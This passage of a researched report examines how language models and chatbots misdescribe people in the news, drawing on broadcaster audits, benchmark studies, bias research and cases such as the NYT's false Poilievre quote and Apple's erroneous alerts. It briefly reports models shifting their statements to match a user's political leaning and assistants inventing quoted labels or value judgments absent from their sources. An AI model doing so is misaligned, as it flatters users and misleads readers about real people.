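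Party names also influence such judges, so a language model is not a neutral second rater. In the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by about 46 points for language models, compared with 22 for human raters. Naming the centrist parties also had an effect. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found the same partisan pattern in human experts and language models when they judged the ideology of news articles.

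Running the same judge again isn't an independent check either. Most of the models in the party experiment gave very similar labels across runs, but their agreement with people was only 0.43 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. A team can check this by testing a judge on a few hundred traits that the team's raters have already labelled.

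Programs can still save people time. In the 2021 basketball project, the best automatic system found 51% of the wrong words, and about half the words it flagged were wrong. A person working from another program's highlights found 68%, and 73% of what they marked was wrong. For a count of traits, a program could find likely passages and suggest labels, while people decide which traits are invented.

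### Traits that disappear before the count

Programs that remove opinions before checking claims can remove invented traits too. Metropolitansky and Larson tell their raters to treat "John Smith is a courageous person" as an interpretation with nothing to verify. They reduce a sentence that calls John, the CEO of a company, "a notable example of strong leadership" to the claim that he is the CEO. VeriScore ignores subjective opinions by design, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, starts from the same definition of a verifiable claim.

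Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how much each method removes. VeriScore excluded 97% of the unverifiable pieces of information in a set of chatbot answers but also lost 44% of the verifiable ones. SAFE, which has no filter for unverifiable information, excluded only 26% of the unverifiable pieces and 13% of the verifiable ones. The unverifiable pieces included advice and speculation, so these figures don't show how many traits each method would remove.

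VeriScore sometimes extracts a claim about a trait and then finds it unsupported. Song and colleagues describe one such claim, that a man named Marshall had ensured, through his "leadership and strategic acumen", that a military manoeuvre went flawlessly. A checker might have to infer this from many documents, and VeriScore had only search snippets.

The way a program handles claims about character can greatly change the measured rate of invention. Suppose a model's descriptions contain 60 claims about offices and acts, of which 6 are inventions, and 40 claims about character, of which 20 are inventions. The true rate is 26%. A program that leaves out the character claims will give a rate of 10%, while one that counts them all as inventions will give 46%.

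Rewording the claims before checking them avoids much of this problem. "Venn is courageous" becomes "The newspaper's articles portray Venn as courageous", which raters can check by reading the articles. The team should also publish how many traits each step removed, so that readers can tell whether a low count means that the model invented few traits or that the steps removed most of them.

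## How often current systems misdescribe people in the news

Nobody appears to have published a measure of how often a current news-tuned model invents traits. The closest evidence comes from tests of general-purpose chatbots, which have counted inaccurate answers, faulty quotations and wrong facts about people. Any of these categories could include invented traits, but also other errors, such as wrong dates. Many of the chatbots also searched the web before answering, which GPT-2 could not do.

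### What journalists found in four assistants

The broadest test is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covered the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries each asked the assistants the same 30 questions, based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" The assistants were told to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

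| Problem | Answers counted | Share with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 2,709 | 45% |
| Sources missing, or not supporting the claim | 2,709 | 31% |
| Inaccuracy, including in quotations | 2,709 | 20% |
| Too little context | 2,709 | 14% |
| Inaccurate quotation | 1,053 that contained a direct quotation | 12% |
| Opinion confused with fact | 2,709 | 6% |
| Editorialising | 2,221 that used or mentioned the broadcaster's material | 6% |

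Much of the 45% comes from sourcing problems, and an answer with a missing link can still be accurate, so the figure is not a rate of false answers. The 20% is closer to one, but many of the errors concerned tariffs, death tolls or laws, not people. An answer with five false statements also counts only once.

By the EBU's counts, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual problems when quotations are excluded, about 14%, compared with 16% to 20% for the other assistants. But it had the highest rate of inaccurate quotations, at 20% of the answers that contained any quotations. Copilot quoted least often and had the lowest rate of inaccurate quotations, 4%.

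The journalists may have applied different standards. One broadcaster found significant accuracy problems in 8% of the answers it judged, and another in 40%. EBU warns against using these figures to rank countries, since each broadcaster judged only about 120 answers, and the differences could come from the assistants' command of each language and from how the journalists used the scale. Project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, but EBU doesn't describe a similar recheck of the answers that passed or estimate how often two journalists would have agreed.

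### What the assistants wrote about people

One of the 30 questions was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Orbán was then Hungary's prime minister. In EBU's translation, Gemini's answer for the German broadcaster ZDF included the words "is described as", followed by a quoted label linking him to Vladimir Putin. The label was not in the source Gemini cited, and EBU concluded that Gemini had apparently made it up. Srivatsa and Srinivasa used the same three words to make GPT-2 produce a trait. Gemini's answer is more misleading than GPT-2's because the quotation marks imply that somebody used those exact words.

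ChatGPT made a subtler error about Jordan Bardella, leader of the French party National Rally, when it wrote that he lacked "experience". The source suggested that he lacked "preparation", a difference that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE called "a very relevant nuance". This is a distorted trait, because a politician can be new to high office but well prepared for it. The two words would probably still get a high similarity score.

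Other answers misreported how an outlet portrays a politician, which is what the GPT-2 studies were meant to reveal. Perplexity attributed a harsh description of Orbán's rule to *Tagesschau*, the news programme of the German broadcaster ARD, but the cited page did not contain it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported what critics said. Even if the criticism of Orbán is fair, a researcher who used these answers to study *Tagesschau* or SVT would attribute to each a view it had not expressed.

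The Orbán question comes closest to asking what a politician is like. Leaving sourcing aside, 40% of the assistants' answers to it had a significant problem, compared with 14% for "Where is Elon Musk from?" and 16% for "Why does Zelensky not wear suits?" With about 90 answers to each question, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the assistants may have struggled because the subject is disputed rather than because it is a person. The rate was 38% for "Is climate change getting better?" and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

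Some answers lost track of who had said what, as the GPT-2 models did, even though the assistants had an article to work from. Copilot took praise for NATO from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra and presented it as fact. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to President Zelensky, although the cited article named her as the speaker. The EBU counted a minor confusion of opinion and fact in about 17% of answers, in addition to the 6% with a significant one.

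Editorialising is the category closest to inventing a trait. The EBU defines it as adding words that imply a point of view or a value judgment absent from the cited source. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had often used "simplistic" methods to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had not used the word. An assistant would also be editorialising if it called Ada Venn, the imaginary mayor, "courageous" and cited a newspaper that had never implied it.

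The 6% still doesn't measure how often systems invent traits. The EBU doesn't report how many of the 141 cases behind that figure concerned people, and the category includes remarks about policies, such as "positive developments" on climate change. The category would also leave out an invention that carries no judgment, such as Venn's fluent Portuguese, which a journalist would have recorded as an inaccuracy or a sourcing problem, if at all.

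A description can also be out of date. In the same study, ChatGPT referred to Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that chatbots were still giving outdated answers in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented old information as current. The questions covered topics such as voter ID and asylum support, so they did not directly test how chatbots describe people.

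Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17. Even when an assistant correctly reported that an outlet had published nothing on a topic, it could draw a false conclusion. Perplexity, for example, found no coverage by the Georgian broadcaster GPB of whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but then wrote that, according to GPB's site, he had not.

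### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, so its own results can be roughly compared over six months. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which might be due to chance.

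The real improvement could be larger or smaller than the figures suggest, because the two rounds differed. The BBC used paid or business versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round harder. But the second set of questions was less likely to include stories that were still developing, which assistants handle badly.

No later round seems to have replaced these results. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Companies had released several generations of models by then, so the percentages, which describe assistants from mid-2025, probably overstate the errors of current ones.

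### Six chatbots and the day's news

A more recent test, from February 2026, had much more favourable results. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) took articles from six regional BBC services over 14 days and had a language model write 2,100 questions about them. Each question asked for a detail, such as a number, a place or the words of a quotation, and offered five possible answers. Six chatbots with web search answered all of the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

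On average, the chatbots chose the right option 88.1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, did worst, at 69.0%. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer because the list always includes the right one, so Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions from April 2026 both ways. On 850 paired answers, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% to 71% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers.

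The lower figure is the better guide to descriptions of people, because users who ask a chatbot about a politician don't usually give it five descriptions to choose from. But it measures only short factual answers that a grader can compare with an article, and a description such as "combative" is easier to get wrong and to dispute.

Three language models also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by cause. In 67, the chatbot had attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and in 23 it had dropped or misapplied a qualifier, for example by confusing "proposed" with "enacted". Both kinds of error resemble distorted traits. Together they make up only 0.7% of the 12,600 answers, but the multiple-choice format kept the number down because the chatbot could not add distortions of its own.

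The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% accuracy compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of this gap to searching, because the chatbots often failed to find the Hindi article and relied on English pages that gave different details. Chatbots may therefore describe a politician covered mostly in Hindi using whatever the English-language press has written.

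Chatbots made far more errors when a question contained a false assumption. The researchers altered a fact in questions about American and Canadian news, for instance by crediting a statistic to a think tank that had not produced it. They gave these questions to four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. Accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and to 19% for GPT-5. In a closer check of 100 questions per chatbot, GPT-5 accepted the false assumption 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which noticed it most often, still accepted it 20% of the time.

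The question "Why is Ada Venn so arrogant?" contains the same kind of assumption. Suzgun and colleagues altered facts, not traits, so we can only guess how often a chatbot would accept this assumption. A trait may be harder to reject than a misattributed figure, because the chatbot is less likely to find a page that contradicts it.

### Facts about people, from memory

Two other tests cover facts about people. One is PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures. According to Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026), the model o1 made up 16% of its answers, o3 33% and o4-mini 48%. Kicevski (2025), in *OpenAI’s Latest GPT Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates, Causes Remain a Mystery*, gives the same figure for o3 but 15% for o1. Both accounts are second-hand, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026.

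The three models in the Blockchain.News item are too few to support its suggestion that newer models may be getting worse. One of them, o4-mini, is also small, so it has less room to store facts about people. A test that includes later models points to a more uneven pattern.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) sent each model the same short request for a biography of himself and counted the mistakes. He is a software researcher who is not widely known, and he could check details that no outside fact-checker could. He used the models' APIs rather than the companies' chat websites.

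Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no factual errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine, and a small OpenAI model that anyone can download made at least ten. Newer models sometimes made more errors than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash made none, and GPT-5.1 made two, while the earlier GPT-5 made none.

Most of the errors were about universities, dates, awards and software he had not written. At least one was closer to a trait. Grok 4 wrongly described him as interested in photography, and readers of the biography would have had no reason to doubt it.

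These are counts of errors per biography, so they depend partly on length. The model with the most errors wrote the longest biography, which was eight times as long as the shortest, written by a model with no errors. Another model, Qwen3-235B, avoided factual errors by not writing a biography and answering that there was no widely recognised person of that name.

One biography of one person can't establish an error rate. Researchers also have publications and university pages that a model may have seen in training, and a town councillor usually doesn't. Still, the zeros show that a current model can write about a little-known person from memory without inventing facts, at least when asked for a career history.

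### How often models guess

How a model responds when it lacks a fact matters most for people who get little news coverage. By 2025 chatbots had largely stopped declining questions about the news. The EBU cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, as they began to search the web.

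A tester can measure how readily a model guesses by leaving out every question that it answered correctly and calculating

guessing rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The questions not answered correctly include those where the model admitted it didn't know, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance.

The guessing rate is easy to confuse with the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60%. It answers 120 of the remaining 200 wrongly and declines the other 80, so about 13% of its answers are wrong. A second model answers only 300 correctly and has a guessing rate of 10%. It answers 70 of the remaining 700 wrongly and declines the other 630, so about 19% of its answers are wrong. The second model guesses much less readily, but a larger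 share of the answers it gives readers are false.

If no article describes a politician's character, the only correct answer to a question about it is that nothing is known. Every question about that politician's traits then counts in the denominator, and the model's readiness to guess matters more than how much it knows. If the rates in the example carried over to traits, the first model would invent a trait six times in ten and the second one time in ten. But rates measured on facts with definite answers might not carry over. A model may supply "experienced" more readily than a date of birth, because "experienced" fits most politicians.

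### With an article and without one

The clearest evidence on whether chatbots answer more accurately when given something to read comes from the February 2026 test. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the American and Canadian questions with web search switched off, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97%, depending on the chatbot, to between 51% and 61%.

Even those lower scores flatter the chatbots' memory, since a blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. If a chatbot knew a share k of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, an accuracy of 57%, about the average without search, would mean

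k + (1 − k) / 5 = 0.57

so k is about 0.46. The rest of its correct answers would be luck.

This was a hard test of memory because the events happened after the models were trained. Training data will include much more about a politician who has been in office for 20 years, so the gap should be smaller for such a person. The test is a fair comparison for a newly appointed minister.

When the chatbots found a correct source, they nearly always chose the right answer. More than 70% of their errors came from finding the wrong page or nothing useful. That is a good reason for a newsroom to supply the article, as the BBC does with Style Assist, instead of leaving a model to search or rely on its training. The wording still needs checking, because ChatGPT had a source for its description of Bardella and still changed the criticism.

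Current systems are far better than GPT-2, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison. Evaluators in the 2022 study judged 36% of the fine-tuned GPT-2 models' outputs relevant and correct. In the EBU study, 80% of answers had no significant accuracy problem, and those answers were usually much longer than GPT-2's sentences.

A current model fine-tuned on one newspaper's archive would start from that stronger position. But if users asked it to describe politicians without giving it any articles, it would have no source to work from, and experiments by Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on so many new facts could make it less accurate. Its error rate could be well above that of a chatbot with web search but still well below GPT-2's.

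## Whether the descriptions show the outlet's view or the model's own leanings

A researcher who compares news outlets can tolerate some invented traits, as long as the differences between two outlets' models come from the coverage. The GPT-2 studies don't establish that the differences come from the coverage. Two models could also describe the same politician differently because of chance, the prompt or leanings that GPT-2 already had, and neither study reported enough comparisons to rule these out.

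Researchers are still interested in the method. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes using models fine-tuned on the tweets of Democrats and Republicans as a "scalable instrument" for mapping partisan worldviews.

### Three politicians and four models

Srivatsa and Srinivasa printed 18 of their models' descriptions of three politicians, grouped by outlet. This is one description, or part of one, from each group:

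| Model trained on | First politician | Second politician | Third politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet 1 | "an immature, perhaps anti-national, protestor" | "a strong woman" | (none printed) |
| Outlet 2 | "a true patriot" | "strong willpower" | (none printed) |
| Outlet 3 | "a classic Party loyalist" | "a strong regional leader" | "a decisive figure" |
| Outlet 4 | "at loggerheads with the Party leadership" | (none printed) | "successful in expanding the Party" |

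They conclude that the descriptions "differ distinctly" between outlets. They do for the first politician, but all three models that described the second called her strong in some way. The third was described as decisive and as successful in expanding the party, and both could easily be true. The outlets therefore seem to disagree mostly about the first politician.

The first politician's descriptions plausibly show the outlets' views. All four models started as the same GPT-2 and went through the same procedure, so the articles were the main planned difference between them. The first three also received the same prompt. Each printed description closely resembled a sentence in its own outlet's articles. If GPT-2 already had a leaning about this politician, all four models started with it, so that leaning alone can't explain why their descriptions differ.

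However, a shared leaning can still create a difference if fine-tuning changes one model more than another. As a simplification, suppose that the share of a model's descriptions that are positive is

share = m + w × (c − m)

Here m is the positive share before fine-tuning, c is the positive share in the outlet's coverage, and w, between 0 and 1, is how far training moved the model towards that coverage. Suppose m is 90% and two outlets each portray a politician positively half the time. One covers the politician constantly, so w is 0.8, and the other rarely does, so w is 0.3. The first model's share is then 58% and the second's is 78%. A researcher comparing the models would see a 20-point gap, even though the two outlets' coverage is equally positive.

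The model's own leaning cancels out only if w is the same for both models. The 2023 training sets ranged from about 25,000 to 104,000 rewritten sentences, so there is little reason to expect equal values.

Two outlets may also have covered different events. For example, if a party loyalist later fell out with the leadership, one outlet may have published more about the quarrel. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained one simple word model on left-wing outlets and another on right-wing outlets, then looked for the words whose use differed most between the two. Only 31% of those words were potentially biased, so most of the largest differences between the models were not signs of slant.

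### Chance and the prompt

A few printed sentences don't show how often a model produces each kind of description. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) sets a better example by listing the most probable next words after "Dr. Fauci is a", with their probabilities. (Anthony Fauci was a leading US government adviser on Covid-19.) The paper compares two GPT-2 models, one fine-tuned on tweets by Republicans and the other on tweets by Democrats. The Republican model's top word was an insult, at 2.96%, but "hero" came third, at 2.13%. The Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.36%.

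The probabilities show a real difference between the two models, but someone could pick single sentences that make the models appear to agree or to be complete opposites. The same could be true of "immature" and "a true patriot", since Srivatsa and Srinivasa don't report how often each model used either description for that politician.

The 2022 study, *Zero-shot Entity and Tweet Characterization with Designed Conditional Prompts and Contexts*, published counts, but its differences between outlets were small enough to be due to chance. The outlets may still have portrayed people differently, because with 80 outputs per person and outlet, two models had to differ by about 8.5 percentage points for the difference to pass the usual significance test. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 640 outputs per person and outlet.

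The prompt can also create a difference, as the 2022 sentiment counts showed, and the fourth model's descriptions of the first politician came from a different prompt. Current chatbots also respond to signs of what the user thinks. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all 21 models in one study changed what they said to match the user's political leaning. If a researcher asks one model about "the embattled minister" and another about "the minister", the word "embattled" may cause any difference between their answers.

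### What models already associate with politicians

Language models have leanings about politicians before anyone fine-tunes them on an outlet's articles. An early study of this, *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), took the names of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata, a public database. In seven languages, models filled in a blank next to each name, and the researchers kept the adjectives and verbs. They measured how strongly a word goes with one sex using pointwise mutual information:

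PMI = log [ p(sex, word) / (p(sex) × p(word)) ]

The PMI is zero if the word appears with one sex as often as expected by chance. Women made up about 20% of the politicians, so if 60% of the uses of "lovely" were next to women's names, the ratio would be 3 and the PMI about 1.1.

In English, the words most associated with women often concerned weakness or appearance, such as "fragile" and "blonde". The words most associated with men more often concerned political beliefs, such as "bolshevik". The models used negative words more often for men in English but for women in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. Larger models were not significantly more biased than smaller ones. In the journal version, Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) add that some words, such as "dead" and "designated", were associated with both men and women.

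These models filled in blanks, whereas GPT-2 continues a text, so the results may not apply to it directly. They still raise the question of whether Outlet 1's model described the second politician above as "a strong woman" because of the outlet's coverage. GPT-2 might have generated that phrase about many female politicians without being trained on the outlet's articles.

Later studies tested chatbots. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Each model first answered a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." The same model then read its answer in a new conversation and rated how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive.

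The ratings varied with the language a model answered in and the region where it was made. American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable towards many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Ratings also differed between models from the same country, with Google's Gemini more favourable than xAI's Grok towards people associated with progressive values.

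Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, so their paper's title goes further than the evidence. A company's training text, its later tuning of the model and its choice of market could all contribute. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", according to Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, which appeared after *npj Artificial Intelligence* had published the study.

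In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 more direct questions about the leaders of 197 countries. The questions were adapted from opinion surveys, and some concerned traits, such as whether a leader can get things done. The models chose from four answers. The researchers converted each answer to a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged the results into a FavScore.

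In English, all eight models gave democratic leaders a higher average score than authoritarian ones. That could be because the democratic leaders governed better, rather than because the models are biased. Comparing languages is a better test of bias, because a leader's record doesn't change when the question is in Mandarin. All eight models scored authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. The gap between the two groups of leaders shrank in six models and grew slightly in the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta.

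The differences were small. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.075, and even the larger figure is less than a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring answers. The researchers asked each question about a leader only once per model and language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta also refused to answer often enough to make their scores less reliable.

### How much of this applies to GPT-2

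GPT-2 itself was one of nine models in a study of news writing. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, took 2,100 real news articles and had each model write three articles from each one's summary. One prompt asked for a left-wing article, one for a right-wing article and one for neither. This produced 56,700 articles. They then calculated

leaning = P(right-wing) − P(left-wing)

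shift = leaning of the generated article − leaning of the real article

Programs trained to classify news produced the probabilities. If they gave a real article a leaning of 0.2 and the generated version −0.1, the shift would be −0.3, or towards the left. Comparing each generated article with its original reduces the effect of a program that rates everything as slightly too left-wing, because the same error affects both articles.

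Models tuned to follow instructions mostly shifted left, GPT-4 most of all. Models without that tuning, including GPT-2, stayed closer to the centre and didn't respond consistently to requests for a left-wing or right-wing article. A second check that used language models as classifiers gave much the same pattern.

GPT-2's general political leaning is probably not a large problem for the two direct studies, though a model that is near the centre on average can still have strong associations with particular people. Leaning would be more of a concern if the studies were repeated with a current model, and researchers would do better to use a version without instruction tuning. The classifiers were also trained to separate "left" from "right" using American and German news, so their labels may not suit politicians elsewhere.

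The second check revealed a problem with using models as judges. Each model tended to rate its own articles as biased in the same direction as the others', but more strongly. Buyl and colleagues had every model rate its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the ratings rather than the descriptions.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Running the same prompts on GPT-2 before fine-tuning shows what it would have written anyway. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) includes this step for models trained on online conversations. The paper also describes earlier work by Guo, Ma and Vosoughi, who trained one model for each of ten American outlets and measured the distance between each pair. That distance shows that two outlets' models differ, but not which one changed from the model it was trained from.

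The 2022 team ran its news prompts on the original GPT-2 but published no counts. For its tweet models, the team measured how far the adjectives were from those of the original GPT-2, and the distances ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the prompt. Because the distances were above zero, the team concluded that the models had learned their descriptions from the tweets. But two batches of output from the same model would also differ, so the team needed to measure the distance between such batches and check that the tweet models' distances were clearly larger.

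Training each outlet's model several times would show how much the results depend on chance during training, such as the order of the articles. Suppose a researcher trains five models per outlet, and every model from one outlet describes a politician more positively than every model from the other. If the outlets made no difference, a split that clean, in either direction, would have a probability of

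2 / 252 ≈ 0.8%

because there are 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five. With three models per outlet the probability is 10%, so three are too few.

Swapping names would test whether a trait comes from the coverage or was already attached to the name. A researcher could exchange the names of the imaginary mayor, Ada Venn, and the union leader, Rosa Lind, throughout the newspaper's articles and train a new model. If the original model described Venn as decisive and the new one describes Lind that way, the trait came from the articles. If the new model still describes Venn as decisive, the trait probably came from GPT-2's earlier training. The test works best with two people of the same sex and similar jobs, since a sentence about "Mayor Rosa Lind" and her trade union would give the model conflicting clues.

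None of these steps shows whether the model has described the coverage correctly. To check that, people have to read a sample of each outlet's articles, without knowing which outlet published them, and record how the articles portray each politician. If the model is correct, its descriptions should differ between outlets in the same way as the readers' records.

A much easier check would be to compare each description with the other outlet's articles too. Srivatsa and Srinivasa already had those articles, but they compared each description only with articles from the same outlet. If "an immature, perhaps anti-national, protestor" matches a sentence from the second outlet just as closely as one from the first, the match with the first is no evidence that the two outlets disagree.

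The study by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to having all of these controls:

| Comparison | 2022 news experiment | 2023 study | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts before fine-tuning | Run, but no counts published | Not reported | Similar prompts, with the party named first |
| Repeated runs | Not reported | Not reported | Five, at least of the generation step |
| Swapped names | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
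| People's judgment of the views in question | Not reported | Not reported | A voter survey |

Jiang and colleagues trained models on about 4.8 million tweets from each party's supporters. The models wrote 1,000 responses about each of 30 people and groups, and a program rated how positive each response was. For each person or group, the researchers then checked whether the more positive model belonged to the party whose voters had given the higher rating in a national survey of 3,080 adults.

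With its best prompt, the fine-tuned GPT-2 was right 97.33% of the time. The original GPT-2, prompted with openings such as "As a Democrat, I think", scored 72% to 77% depending on the wording, hardly better than the 70% it would get by always answering "Democrats". Fine-tuning clearly taught the models something about the two parties' views. But GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no fine-tuning on the tweets, scored 93.33% with its best prompt. A correct answer about a well-known politician therefore doesn't prove that a model learned it from the text under study.

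They also tried a method without a language model, which found the tweets that mentioned each person's surname or each group's name and averaged how positive they were. This got 28 of the 30 right, also 93.33%, while the fine-tuned models averaged about 29. The small difference is not surprising, because 65% to 70% of the responses the researchers checked were copies of tweets in the training data.

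The search also helped explain the odd result that both parties' models rated the Democratic politician Andrew Yang highly. It ranked him first in Democrats' tweets and third in Republicans', so his high rating was already present in the sample of tweets. A researcher studying an outlet could run the same kind of search on its articles before training a model, and then read the sentences behind each result.

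## What harm a false description does, and who answers for it

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as saying something he had not said. An AI tool had summarised his views, and the newspaper printed the summary as his words. In the false quotation, he called members of parliament who had left his party for the governing Liberals "turncoats" and told them to resign at once.

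Cyca (2026) reports in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that the next day a reader named Iris told the reporter on Bluesky that the remark did not seem to be in any of Poilievre's March speeches, where the article had placed it. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. A spokesperson said the reporter had used the tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and it had returned links to a video of a speech along with what looked like a transcript. The spokesperson said the correction took so long because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

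In the April speech that the corrected article quotes, Poilievre said that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The false version kept his disapproval but changed the remedy and added an insult. It made him seem harsher than the speech did, though it used no adjectives to describe him. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, states only that he did not say "turncoats" in that speech, so he may have used the word elsewhere.

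The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A note added to the web page doesn't reach people who read the paper copy, and Cyca doubts that many online readers saw it either.

The Times declined to name the tool, and there is no sign that it was a news-tuned model. The error resembles one Gemini made about Viktor Orbán, when it put its own label inside quotation marks. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists several more. The Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations it could not verify in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, its former editor-in-chief, who had relied on AI summaries of reports. In 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box that got an author's prizes and books wrong. Politiken had a tool that writes fact boxes from its own archive, but someone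 had used a general one instead, and nobody checked the result.

### False news under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries, which condense the alerts waiting on a phone into one short message, reached British iPhones in December 2024. Summaries of BBC alerts looked as if they came from the BBC, and that month one falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more false alerts on 3 January 2025, and Willison (2024) records another, based on a New York Times headline.

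| Person | What the news story reported | What Apple's summary made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Littler, darts player | He had won his semi-final | He had won the championship |
| Rafael Nadal, tennis player | Apparently a story about another player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, who is Brazilian and openly gay | The other player's nationality and sexuality, under Nadal's name |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | An international court had issued a warrant for his arrest | He had been arrested |

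These distortions are of the kinds the GPT-2 models produced. One summary moved a description from one person to another, and another presented a possible event as one that had already happened. Littler won the final that evening, so the alert about him was false for only a few hours, but the story it summarised never supported it.

Fine-tuning played a different part in the feature than in the GPT-2 studies. Apple (2024) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the phone and uses a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each task. The company trained the summarising adapter on examples written by a larger model and left the main model's weights unchanged. The training therefore taught the model how to write a summary, not how any outlet portrays people, and the model had the text of the alerts to work from. Apple's description doesn't show whether the adapter,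 the small model or the need for brevity caused the errors. Apple does acknowledge that summaries sometimes lose important nuance.

A separate test suggests that the phone's model also fills gaps with assumptions about people. In *On-Device Foundational Biases*, AI Forensics had the model summarise 900 ambiguous social scenarios. It invented an association in 15% of them, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. A Google model a third the size did so in 6% of the scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate for ordinary headlines is probably lower.

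Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. It then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025, after another summary appeared under the Washington Post's name with the false news that Pete Hegseth had been fired (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*; Straight Arrow News, *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*). Apple kept the summaries for other apps and put them in italics.

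The news summaries returned with a later version of the phone's software, iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes an option to turn them on and a red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Apple advises users to verify the information, which leaves the checking to readers. They would have to open the full story and lose the time the summary was supposed to save.

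The false alerts carried the BBC's name, although the BBC had neither written nor approved them. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called such errors "a blow to the outlet's credibility".

### Whether readers would notice

A false statement does less damage if people can hear that it is wrong. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, tested this with *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other well-known guests answer questions from an audience. They took 520 answers by 112 public figures and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions in each person's name. The model received only the question and the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. (404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* describes the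 chatbot as trained on the programme, but the study involved no fine-tuning.)

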